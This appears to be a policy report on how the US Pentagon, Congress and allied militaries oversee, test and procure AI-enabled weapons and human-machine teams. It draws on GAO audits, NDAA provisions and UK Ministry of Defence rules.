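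Congress has let the Pentagon decide what the policy says and has focused on finding out how the department uses it. Lawmakers already receive notice of any change to the directive and, under the defence act for fiscal 2025, a yearly report on lethal autonomous weapons.

In AGORA's text, the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* adds a requirement that the secretary notify the defence committees within 30 days of issuing any waiver under Directive 3000.09 or a successor. The notice must explain the reason for the waiver, describe the weapon and state how long the waiver is likely to last. It must be unclassified but can have a classified annex. The section also adds legal reviews to the yearly report.

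The requirement to notify Congress of waivers closes a gap, since the directive doesn't require it. But the notice can arrive a month after the decision, by which time troops may have used the weapon. It also covers only waivers, so if a programme classifies its drone as semi-autonomous, there is no senior review to waive and Congress gets no notice. If the rewritten directive narrowed the review, Congress would hear about fewer weapons without any change in the law.

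The Senate Armed Services Committee proposed going much further for fiscal 2027. According to Liang, its draft would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" and the existing review process into law, so that a defense secretary could no longer remove them by rewriting a directive. Weapons would have to allow human supervision, include a way to intervene or stop them, have a fail-safe that enables manual control, and keep records of how they selected targets. The department would set up a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

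The draft generally permits autonomous weapons, and the committee urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. Republicans on the panel accepted text that largely follows a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons. The only outright ban is on using AI or autonomy to decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The committee didn't adopt Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to ban AI from nuclear targeting as well.

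The supervision requirement could be the most demanding part. The Congressional Research Service explains that militaries want autonomous weapons partly for places where jamming cuts communications. If supervision means a working link to an operator, the Senate text would rule out the fourth instruction in the table, which the directive allows with senior approval. If it means only that a commander monitors the mission as far as conditions allow, the requirement adds much less.

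The House committee's shorter version would tell the Pentagon to update the directive, taking account of many of the same issues, but would leave most of the details to the department. The U.S. Senate's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) reached the Senate calendar on 15 June with the Senate committee's provisions in it. Neither version had become law by early December. If the House approach prevails, the Pentagon will decide how much human judgement is appropriate while under a presidential order to adopt AI faster.

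## How much testing and safety staffing do AI programmes get?

Whichever weapons rules Congress adopts, Pentagon staff will have to check that programmes follow them. The armed services and defence agencies do most of that checking on their own systems, and two small central offices oversee them. The Responsible AI Division guides the department on making AI safe and trustworthy, and the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation supervises realistic trials of weapons. Both have far fewer staff than the department once planned. Outsiders know more about this staffing than about how much testing any particular AI system gets.

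### Six tenets and three members of staff

The Pentagon adopted ethical principles for AI in February 2020, and in May 2021 the deputy secretary of defense set out six tenets for putting them into practice. The tenets cover governance, warfighter trust, the product and acquisition life cycle, requirements validation, cooperation with allies and other partners, and the workforce. Two matter most for teaming. Under warfighter trust, the department promised testing, training and real-time monitoring so that troops would know when to rely on a system. Under requirements validation, it promised to build responsible AI into the requirements themselves, which suppliers have to pay attention to.

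GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an audit published in October 2026, reports that officials divided this work into 64 lines of effort in a 2022 plan. They presented responsible AI as a way to speed adoption, reasoning that troops who trust a system will use it sooner. The West Point experiment offers some support for this reasoning, since cadets gave more weight to an adviser described as extensively tested.

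The tenets don't bind programmes the way a department instruction would. Alissa Czyz, who directed the audit, told NPR that they come from a memo the department has signalled people should implement (KJZZ, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, 2026). As of April 2026, 29 of the 64 lines of effort were still incomplete.

A 2023 memo authorised ten posts for responsible AI, including an AI ethicist, but the department had filled only three by February 2026. By then it had reported 378 AI use cases, and the true number is probably higher. The services and agencies appointed their own responsible AI leads, so the three staff don't cover every case alone, but they can't examine many in any depth.

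Officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a reorganisation. In August 2025 the department had made its AI office, which contains the division, report to the under secretary for research and engineering instead of directly to the deputy secretary. Someone who wants to raise a safety concern with the deputy secretary now has to go through an official whose job is to promote new technology.

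The Pentagon's Responsible AI Working Council, where the services and agencies compare problems, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed other priorities, including guidance on generative AI, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). Four Pentagon components told GAO that they had problems during the gap that collaboration could have eased. Air Force officials, for example, struggled to learn about other components' practices while building their own oversight structure, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog summary of the GAO audit.

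The council still has no charter setting out who does what or how often it meets. GAO recommended that the department write one and deal with the staffing shortage. The department agreed to both but had done neither by 22 October. It has also been slow to act on an older GAO recommendation to set a timeline for defining and identifying its AI workforce. In August 2024 it promised to label the relevant jobs by September 2026 but said it would need extra money, and a year later it had given GAO no further update.

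### What ten components told the auditors

GAO surveyed ten components of the department: the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force and Marine Corps, two intelligence agencies, the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, Special Operations Command and Cyber Command. Each answered about one AI use case, such as automatic target recognition or agentic AI. The survey ran from 12 June to 14 August 2025, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026).

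| Subject of the question | Answers from the ten components |
|---|---|
| Risks of using the system in operations | Six had identified some, four had not |
| Continuous monitoring after deployment | Seven expected it, three didn't know |
| Requirements aligned with the responsible AI tenets | Four reported a lack of alignment |
| Bodies to oversee AI, set out in guidance | Nine had created them or begun to |
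| Oversight activities, set out in guidance | Seven had taken steps towards them |

According to KJZZ, four officials said that their requirements weren't "aligned with Responsible AI tenets", which could mean that the requirements conflicted with the tenets. EconoTimes reports them as saying that no requirements matched the tenets, which suggests that the requirements left them out. Omission seems more likely, since few officers would write a requirement for an unreliable system, and tenets that came in a memo are easy to leave out. Omission still matters because a supplier has no obligation on monitoring or operator trust if nobody wrote them into the requirement.

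Every system that recognises targets or processes surveillance carries some operational risk, so the four offices that reported finding none do not necessarily have safer systems than the six that found some. The four may not have looked yet, and there could be an innocent reason for that, since some of the projects were at an early stage.

Three officials didn't know whether anyone would monitor their system after deployment. Monitoring matters more for AI than for ordinary software, because a model can get worse without anyone changing it. If the enemy repaints its vehicles, a recognition system that found 90% of them may find 70%, and operators will see fewer alarms and may conclude that there are fewer vehicles.

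At least two of the nine components that had or planned an oversight body had taken no steps towards oversight activities. Some also described obstacles that better staffing wouldn't remove. A Marine Corps respondent said the department's responsible AI tools weren't available on classified systems, and an Air Force respondent complained of too little information about the data and algorithms in suppliers' proprietary models. Military targeting work is largely classified, so a toolkit that runs only on unclassified networks won't cover many of the systems that could do the most harm.

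Ten answers are too few to show how common any of this is. GAO didn't choose the ten cases at random, and it says the results don't generalise. Even in a random sample of the department's AI systems, finding a problem in four of ten would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from 12% to 74%, at 95% confidence. The officials were also describing their own projects, which usually makes answers more favourable. The survey closed five months before Hegseth's January memorandum, so it can't show the effects of his push for speed. Its results are better read as a baseline from a period when the working council wasn't meeting.

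Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Military Times that responsible AI should mean AI that works in operations. By his definition, the four officials had reported a gap in effectiveness as well as ethics. Hegseth's January definition is narrower and concerns ideological tuning and suppliers' limits on use.

### Fewer people to oversee weapons tests

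Congress created the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983, partly so that someone outside the services would report on whether their weapons worked. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to drop any function that was redundant or not required by law, and to cut its civilian staff. The office then had 126 civilian positions, 106 of them filled. The cuts reduced it to 30, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns*. By September 2025 it had recovered to 45 positions, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

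Hegseth argued that the office had accumulated duplicate and non-essential work that slowed the fielding of weapons. He put the saving at $300 million a year. That is about $3.1 million for each of the 96 positions cut, far more than a civil servant costs, so he must have expected most of the saving to come from something else, probably support contracts. His argument about delay is more important than the saving, which is about half of one percent of what the Pentagon requested for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group in fiscal 2027.

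GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (June 2026) reports that the changes streamlined some processes. But the office's action officers, who each follow particular weapons, said they had been given more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They thought this raised the risk that troops would receive weapons with undocumented shortfalls. A stoppage on a support contract also disrupted access to test data for about two months, and the loss of secure workspace made classified oversight harder.

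The office had 173 programmes on its oversight list in 2025, and 90 came off after Hegseth's order. Some had been cancelled or merged with others, and officials decided that others no longer needed oversight. Cancelled programmes don't need oversight, so the important figure is how many of the 90 are still going ahead without oversight by the office.

A rough count shows why the shorter list matters.

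| | Programmes | Civilian staff or positions | Programmes for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the order | 173 | 106 | 1.6 |
| Straight after, with the old list | 173 | 30 | 5.8 |
| With 90 programmes removed and staff partly restored | 83 | 45 | 1.8 |

These figures are approximate because they include administrative staff, leave out military officers, and assume that the office added no programmes. By this measure, the load per person is nearly back to normal, but only because the list of programmes is less than half as long. The ratio also does not account for differences in expertise. GAO identified gaps in areas including electronic warfare, which includes the jamming that can cut an operator's link to a drone.

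The wider civilian cuts had a similar weakness. GAO found that the department had no plan to assess what it had learned from them.

### Can a programme choose a route with less testing?

The action officers also worried that the services could use the five-year middle tier of acquisition to avoid some operational and live-fire testing. GAO reports this as a concern and doesn't say that any service has done it. The department has more at stake on that route than before, with at least $49 billion planned for 23 of its most expensive programmes.

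The route works only if the technology is nearly ready, which it often isn't. Between 2018 and 2025, 18 of 40 programmes entered it with immature technology, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (July 2026). Of the eight programmes GAO examined that are currently on the route, seven still had technologies that needed more development. Some programmes ended without producing anything fit to field.

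A service that buys an AI teammate through a fast route can therefore get an unfinished product and have fewer people to notice its faults. The software may fly an aircraft well and still be immature as a partner if no trial has shown that operators catch its mistakes. GAO recommended that the department require mature technology at the start or develop the immature parts separately, and the department agreed. The Air Force didn't follow that sequence with its drone wingmen, ordering the aircraft before choosing their main software.

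### The software pathway and its eighteen documents

The software acquisition pathway has two phases. In the planning phase, a programme office writes strategies for acquisition, testing, cybersecurity and support. In the execution phase, it releases software in short cycles, with users involved throughout.

In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Purdue University researchers Lugo and Davis (2026) tested whether this procedure suits AI. They traced a hypothetical AI programme and a hypothetical conventional software programme through the planning phase. Wherever an office would have to write a document or make a decision, they judged whether the official guidance gave explicit help, partial help or none.

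The pathway consistently supported modular design and cybersecurity, and Lugo and Davis consider it a workable basis for frequent releases and for testing AI. Its support was weak or absent for four tasks specific to AI: governing the training data, tracing a model back to its origins, deciding when to retrain it, and managing declines in its performance over time.

Guidance on some of these matters exists, but mostly in supplementary documents rather than those a programme office has to fill in. The researchers list 20 documents that acquisition staff may need. Three of them each apply to a different service, so 18 are relevant to an office in any one service. Five of those 18 deal specifically with AI, and all five are supplementary. The pathway's instruction dates from October 2020, as does most of the thinking behind its forms.

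A busy office could therefore complete every required strategy without stating how far performance may fall before someone must act. In the example of the repainted vehicles, the office would need records of the system's performance in the field, a threshold for retraining, and the right to collect and use images of the new paint. If the contract covers none of these, the supplier can charge for them later. This may partly explain why three of GAO's ten respondents didn't know whether anyone would monitor their system.

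The study is limited because both programmes were imaginary and the researchers judged documents without watching an office use them. A programme manager may do better or worse than the study suggests, depending on whether they have the experience to know where to look. The list of documents also dates from November 2025, before Hegseth's memorandum and the September 2026 instruction that made the pathway the normal route for software.

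Lugo and Davis recommend adding an AI branch to the existing pathway, rather than creating a separate procedure, and changing the documents that offices already write. This would cost much less than hiring testers. For example, the test strategy could ask "At what error rate will you retrain or withdraw the model?" An office that couldn't answer would have found a gap in its plan.

### Which safeguards can officials waive?

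Moving safeguards into the main documents would make them harder to miss, but Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board could still waive any that aren't set in statute.

| Safeguard | Where it comes from | Could the board waive it? |
|---|---|---|
| The responsible AI tenets | A 2021 memo | Yes |
| Planning for the human operator | Department instructions | Yes, unless a law requires the same thing |
| Retesting operators after a model update | Policy or contract, if anyone writes it in | Yes, if it is only policy |
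| Operational testing of major weapons before full production | Law | No |
| A standard framework for assessing AI models | Law, due June 2027 | No |

The safeguards for human-machine teams are mostly in the first three rows. The law gives more protection to the testing of whole weapons, and the assessment framework could cover some of the gap. Section 1533 of the fiscal 2026 defence act sets assessment standards and calls for a process to review and approve AI uses, according to *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA*, a summary by ARI, which lobbied on the act. The board has its widest power over new AI until that process exists.

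There is a good argument for such a board, because department rules accumulate and officials who inherit a pointless one often have no authority to drop it. A board that can remove a duplicate security form in a week is useful. The danger is that it will waive too many checks, because it considers rules one at a time, and the case for speed is always specific while the benefit of a check is spread over many programmes. It could reduce that danger by publishing each waiver, or at least sending it to the test office.

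In September 2026, Hegseth changed the approval process for counter-drone weapons. His order limits repeat safety reviews and requires written reasons for each refusal and a report of any delay beyond 30 days.

Requiring written reasons for refusals helps expose officials who refuse out of habit, and a well-founded refusal should stand up to scrutiny. But the order doesn't require reasons for approvals. An official who receives twelve requests in a month might have time to examine only six properly. For the rest, they can write justifications for refusing, let the deadline pass and explain themselves to the secretary's office, or sign. Signing takes the least time and leaves the least record. Requiring approvers to list the known faults they are accepting would balance the burden and give the next unit a record of those faults.

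The limit on repeat reviews saves real effort when two services buy the same jammer, but the department would take a much greater risk by extending it to systems whose software changes often. The drone wingmen, for example, could have dozens of new software combinations a year, and someone would need to decide each time whether the change was material.

### Does speed find faults or hide them?

Hegseth said in November 2025 that his approach was "to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk". Acquisition risk is the chance that a programme wastes money or buys something flawed, and operational risk is the chance that troops fight without what they need or with equipment that fails. The Air Force defended its drone wingman programme in the same terms after the April crash.

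Delaying a weapon for testing can kill people, and how many depends on the threat. Suppose one counter-drone weapon in ten has a dangerous fault that three more months of testing would catch, and that would otherwise cause ten casualties before troops noticed it. Testing then prevents one casualty on average. If troops are under regular attack and the weapon would prevent one casualty a month, the delay leads to three casualties, so commanders should field it now. At a quiet base where the weapon would prevent one casualty in two years, the delay leads to about an eighth of a casualty on average, so they should test first.

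The numbers are invented, but the example shows that the argument depends on how much harm people suffer while they wait and whether troops notice the fault. The harm differs by a factor of 24 between the two bases, so a rule that treats every delay as equally dangerous will be right for the first base and wrong for the second. As with pilots' feedback on missed warnings, users may never report a classifier that ignores a new type of drone. The figure of ten casualties is based on the assumption that somebody eventually connects the losses to the software.

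GAO's audits support parts of both positions. The most expensive programmes now take more than 12 years on average to deliver a capability, which is a strong argument against the old way of working, and GAO itself recommends fielding a basic version and improving it with users. But it attributes much of the delay to immature technology, optimistic schedules and overly prescriptive requirements, and cutting the staff who oversee operational tests would fix none of these. Most programmes in the July assessment reported using feedback from end users, but few had formal agreements with them about development, and without one, whether a unit's comments are considered depends on who has time to listen.

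The case for early fielding is therefore strongest for equipment that troops need urgently and whose failures are obvious, and weakest for software that advises or identifies targets, where the worst mistakes look like normal operation. Early fielding also doesn't justify shrinking the test office, because a department that fields systems sooner has to find more of their faults in service and needs staff to collect and interpret what users see. In a letter of 21 September, Senators Jack Reed, Mark Warner and Chris Coons expressed concern that the department had put adoption and "experimentation" ahead of effective governance.

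### A register of AI incidents

The services already investigate serious accidents, as the drone crash in April showed. But when an alert operator rejects an AI system's bad recommendation, there is no accident to investigate. Such near misses can expose problems before they cause harm, yet each unit currently largely decides whether to record them. Six of GAO's ten components said that sharing resources and good practice would help them apply the tenets.

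Pooling units' reports would reveal faults that a single unit would probably miss. Suppose a fault appears on average once in 2,000 hours of use, and ten units each use the system for 500 hours a year. Someone would probably need to see the fault twice to stop treating it as a fluke, and a given unit has about a 3% chance of that in a year. Across all ten units, the chance of at least two sightings is about 71%. That figure assumes every unit reports what it sees, but operators won't if they expect blame for trusting the machine or for overriding it. Civil aviation deals with this by letting pilots report confidentially to NASA, which doesn't regulate them.

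The House and Senate drafts of the fiscal 2027 defence act both provide for AI incident reporting, and the Senate draft would add a separate repository for autonomous weapons. Congress had passed neither draft by early December, so the department had no statutory duty to run either system.

If the provisions become law, the Barrier Removal Board won't be able to waive them. If negotiators drop them, the department could still set up a register by its own order, and the Responsible AI Division would be the obvious office to run it. Its staff would have to read the reports, look for patterns and warn the units concerned. If each of the 378 known use cases produced one report a month, the division would receive about 4,500 a year, or 1,500 for each of its three current staff.

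## How do other militaries buy and oversee AI?

The Pentagon's central responsible AI office has three people. Britain's Ministry of Defence gives much of the same work to 17 senior officers and officials, one in each of its organisations. This section compares the two systems, then looks at NATO, Australia and China. For each, it covers what the teaming policy requires, how AI is bought, who signs off on safety, and what evidence shows that anyone does. Britain publishes enough to answer these questions fairly fully.

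### Britain's idea of a team

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Human-Machine Teaming* (2018) is a non-binding concept note meant to guide later policy. It rejects designs that "automate what you can, leave the humans to fill in the remainder", on the grounds that they would be cheap but neither resilient nor effective. It says operators should be able to vary the amount of automation during a task, so that they can hand low-risk work to the machine and concentrate on whatever is ambiguous. The machine would need to alert people early enough for them to act, but the note, like the American guide with its "enough time", leaves others to decide how many seconds that requires.

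The note reports that in 2016 trials, the ministry's defence laboratory and the company QinetiQ found that operators could handle up to four or five systems at once if none needed concentrated attention. An operator can keep watching four video feeds, but someone flying a drone through difficult terrain under threat will ignore everything else, whether they mean to or not. Other trials suggested that one operator can control a swarm of 80 or more aircraft if the swarm appears to them as a single object.

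That last result is relevant to the UK's current plans for drone swarms. In the Ministry of Defence's *British companies to access prized Ukraine data to develop AI drone swarms* (September 2026), officials describe a few people directing many drones, "always with appropriate human involvement". An operator can manage 80 drones as one object because the display hides the individual drones, so the operator is unlikely to notice if three of them pick the wrong target.

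The 2018 writers also warned that if AI leaves the operator with only one rational choice, the result is "the illusion of a human made decision". War on the Rocks calls this the triage trap. The warning matters more now that Britain is spending more than £1 billion on a Digital Targeting Web to speed up battlefield decisions (BBC, *UK turns to AI and drones for new battlefield strategy*, 2025).

British policy has changed most in how it defines autonomy. In 2018 the ministry said it had no plans to develop lethal autonomous weapons, but it defined an autonomous system as one "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". Few machines could meet that test, so the statement ruled out little. *Shifting definitions* (2018), by the campaign group Article 36, points to signs in the concept note that the ministry was becoming more flexible about the definition. The ministry's 2024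 rules describe a system that *acts* on high-level goals set by people, which would cover a drone told to attack any aircraft of one type.

### How Britain buys

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Human Machine Teaming (HMT)* (2022) advertised a three-year, £300 million framework agreement for Army robots. It divides the work into four lots: hardware, software, networks, and professional services, which include safety, human factors and ethics. Listing human factors among the things to buy at least makes it visible, though the notice doesn't specify how much of the £300 million it would get. One company could also win all four lots, and would then be advising on the safety of its own robots unless a later contract kept the roles apart.

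The UK government's Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 blamed slow procurement on a system that puts reducing risk and reaching consensus ahead of innovation. It recommended spending 10% of the equipment budget on novel technologies each year (UK Defence Journal, *Britain's new Strategic Defence Review published*). Hegseth gave a similar explanation that November. A commentary from RUSI, a London defence institute, questions whether the culture will change quickly, since it is something "the system has consistently struggled with" (*The Strategic Defence Review and the Challenge of Turning Ambition into Action*).

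The ministry can buy quickly when it skips competition. In December 2025 it announced a three-year contract worth about £240 million with Palantir, a US data-analysis company, saying that only Palantir had the necessary expertise. It paid the company $375 million in the decade to March 2026, but published contracts totalled $128 million, according to a Financial Times analysis reported in Fakti.bg's *British government paid Palantir $247 million more than published contracts*. At least one secret contract explains part of the difference.

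British law requires departments to publish a contract within 90 days or state that they are withholding it. *MoD failed to publish £240m Palantir contract* (Amin, 2026) reports that the ministry did neither for its £240 million deal with Palantir. *Revealed* (Amin and Geoghegan, 2026) reports that Palantir had also led an undisclosed review of how the ministry buys software. The review recommended less paperwork, lighter scrutiny of new deals and the expansion of existing contracts without new competition. The ministry rejected only one of the review's 35 recommendations outright. Both articles come from a campaigning newsletter, though it obtained the documents through freedom of information requests.

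Britain also has a modular policy, on a much smaller scale. In December 2026 the government awarded £3.1 million to Arondite, a British start-up, for software that would let the ministry switch between suppliers' AI models without replacing the systems underneath, according to LBC's *British AI firms handed first contracts in £180m government scheme*. The Palantir contract is worth nearly 80 times as much. If Arondite's software works, the ministry will be able to change models quickly but, like the US military, will face the problem of retesting operators each time.

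### Who signs off in Britain

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as Joint Service Publication 936, applies to everything from personnel software to weapons. Projects must involve users in testing after software updates and model retraining. They must also write requirements for the human side, with acceptance criteria. These criteria are close to the pass mark that American teaming notices have mostly lacked, though each project still chooses its own threshold.

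The British rules classify all AI by ethical risk, and the risk rating determines who must approve a system. The American directive instead classifies weapons by who selects the target. The British ministry declines to list acceptable systems because it judges compliance by how a system works. It expects "meaningful human control" through human involvement suited to the context.

| Ethical risk | Who approves |
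|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The second permanent under secretary, one of the ministry's top civil servants, or ministers in exceptional cases |
| Major | A department-wide body, such as the investment approvals committee |
| Moderate or minor | The service or agency itself, which can delegate further |

Officials base the rating on residual risk, the risk that remains if every safeguard works as intended. This is standard practice, but it's awkward when the safeguard is a person. Suppose an AI makes ten wrong recommendations in every hundred. If a project assumes that the operator catches nine of them, only one gets through, and the service might approve the system itself. If operators catch only half, five get through. The project would have understated the risk by a factor of five and sent the decision to someone too junior. A project should have to test its assumption in a trial with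 planted errors before using it to lower the rating.

Alongside this ladder, each organisation appoints a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who must ensure that suitable assurance is in place. Its executive board sends the second permanent under secretary a yearly statement of ethical assurance, backed by auditable evidence. When a system moves from the developers to the forces, the officer on the receiving side must understand and accept its risks.

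These officers don't certify anything. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) states that they are not testers or developers, and that project owners manage most risks locally and escalate the significant ones. If a drone misidentifies a target, the senior officer is accountable for whether a proper process existed, and the project's risk owner is accountable for the drone. Some organisations will find this easier to staff than a central office, because they can add support where AI use grows. But the officer works for an organisation that may badly want the system, whereas American senior reviewers at least sit outside the programme.

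The British rules require a project to assure and document the provenance of all data used to train and test an AI system, including third parties' data. Buyers of the big commercial models usually can't inspect the training data, so it's hard to see how a project using one could comply with this requirement as written. A project can "tailor" the rules if it assesses and manages the extra risk. In its cover note, the ministry calls the document an "aiming point or ideal end state" and gives no date for reaching it.

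### Does it happen?

The 2025 report is the best public evidence, though it is the ministry's assessment of its own work. Implementation is at a "formative stage". All 17 statements describe access to skilled people as crucial, and the ministry calls the shortage its most significant challenge. Some of the experts who support the senior officers do so on top of their main jobs. Several findings would be familiar to US officials, including that organisations want more consistent contract terms and that those too inexperienced to judge what they are buying risk duplicating each other's work.

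The ministry concludes that its governance matches its level of AI activity. This is difficult to check because the report doesn't count AI systems, incidents, refused approvals or systems taken out of service, and the individual statements aren't public. The summary includes a promise to act on "the report's recommendations", but the published version doesn't list them. More than half of the organisations had introduced AI ethics guidance and training, one of the few results reported as a proportion.

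At a May 2024 meeting of the UK Ministry of Defence's AI ethics panel, officials were told that "Responsible AI is not free" and needs a budget for training, skills and technical assurance (*MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes*, 2024). In November 2026 a freedom of information request showed that the ministry doesn't centrally track the use of AI in policy documents and leaves staff to verify the output themselves (Thomas, *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents*, 2026). The 2024 rules require anything made with AI to be identified as such, but exclude common office tools when the resulting risk is low, so much of this drafting may fall outside them.

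### NATO

NATO adopted six principles for military AI in October 2021: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Governability includes being able to detect unintended effects and switch a system off. Member states apply the principles through their own procedures and approve their own weapons. The UK Ministry of Defence says its principles closely align with NATO's. In late 2024 it was supporting a NATO review board that was developing a certification standard for responsible AI.

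NATO buys some systems for its own headquarters. In March 2025 it bought Maven Smart System NATO, a version of Palantir's command software that combines intelligence and helps staff with targeting and planning. NATO took six months to go from setting out the requirement to buying the system, and it expected its operational command to start using it within 30 days of the April announcement. Much of the speed came from buying a finished product that American forces already used, which also makes sharing information easier. But the United States, NATO and Britain now all depend on one company for similar work, so a fault in a shared component could mislead several headquarters at once. NATO doesn't appear to have published any trial of how often its staff catch the system's mistakes.

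### Australia's Ghost Bat

Australia's closest equivalent to the American drone wingmen is the MQ-28 Ghost Bat, which Boeing developed there with the air force. In a 2025 demonstration, an operator aboard an E-7A radar aircraft directed two of the drones. That December, a Ghost Bat working with an E-7A and a crewed fighter destroyed a target drone with an air-to-air missile. At the same time, the government announced about A$1.4 billion for the programme, including six operational aircraft. It made this commitment after a live shot at a real target, whereas the US Air Force signed its production contracts a month before its drone fired at a digital one.

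Australia relies on its existing military controls for safety. In a 2019 paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons, it described a "system of control" that runs from design and legal review through training and rules of engagement to assessment after an attack. Officials argued that control comes from all these layers together, not from a single moment of human approval. The Patriot and Aegis record partly supports that argument, since the crews' doctrine and training mattered as much as the settings. The paper doesn't show that each layer has worked for the Ghost Bat, and Australia appears to have published no results on how its pilots perform with the drone.

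### China

Chinese official texts are clearer about principles than procedures. China's 2019 defence white paper described warfare as moving towards "intelligent" forms. In a December 2021 paper to the UN, China urged states to keep weapons under human control and make sure people can stop them at any time.

China gave the UN talks in 2018 a narrow definition of a fully autonomous weapon. A system had to have five features, including being impossible to stop once started, killing indiscriminately and evolving beyond human expectations. A drone that chose its own targets but had a working off switch would not meet this definition, though it could need two rounds of senior approval in the United States.

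China's procurement notices reveal more about its military buying than its doctrine does. Researchers at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology studied 343 AI-related military contracts from 2020 and found many young private technology companies among the suppliers. So China, too, draws on its commercial sector, though the notices contain little about testing with operators. China has published nothing comparable to Directive 3000.09 or the British rules. Its forces may have classified procedures of this kind, but outsiders can't tell from official statements.

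### What the EU AI Act leaves out

The EU's AI Act of 2024 won't fill these gaps for European forces, because Article 2(3) excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever makes them. If a company sells the same image-recognition product to an army and a police force, the Act can still apply to the civilian use. It also applies to a military system that is later used for civilian purposes.

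Several other rules govern the excluded systems:

- International humanitarian law limits how forces may attack, and Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states that have joined it to review whether a new weapon is lawful.
- National defence ministries set their own approval and testing rules.
- The European Defence Fund, which pays for joint research and development, can't finance lethal autonomous weapons that rule out meaningful human control over strikes on people, with an exception for defensive countermeasures.

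The third is effectively a purchasing condition. A government that pays for a weapon entirely from its own budget can avoid it.

None of these sets an error rate for a human-machine team. Lawyers reviewing a targeting aid may assess whether forces can use it lawfully, but someone still has to measure whether tired analysts accept its bad suggestions.

### Different rules, or just different secrecy?

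Some contrasts between countries would survive full publication, and others might not.

| Contrast | Where it lies |
|---|---|
| Britain rates all AI by risk, while the US reviews certain weapons by how they select targets | The rules |
| Britain requires user testing after retraining; US practice depends more on the programme and contract | The rules, though British projects can tailor theirs |
| Congress has written some reporting duties into law, while JSP 936 is ministry policy | The rules |
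| The US has published audit findings on missing oversight, and Britain mostly describes progress | Largely who asked the questions |
| China has no public approval process for autonomous weapons | Unknown |

The fourth row is the easiest to misread because the two countries' answers were collected differently. Congress's auditors questioned the American components, while British organisations reported to their own ministry, which summarised their answers. Some of the 17 British officers might well admit to the same gaps if outside auditors asked them the same questions.

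Each government also withholds a different part of its process. The American weapons directive specifies who must give approval and what they must check, but the Pentagon doesn't disclose which weapons they have reviewed. The British ministry publishes its levels of approval but not its risk assessment toolkit, Part 2 of JSP 936 (AI Knowledge Tree's *Supporting Resources*). An outsider can therefore see that a "major" risk goes to a higher committee but not what makes a risk major. The toolkit probably contains little that would help an enemy, and publishing it would let Parliament and suppliers check whether similar systems get similar ratings.
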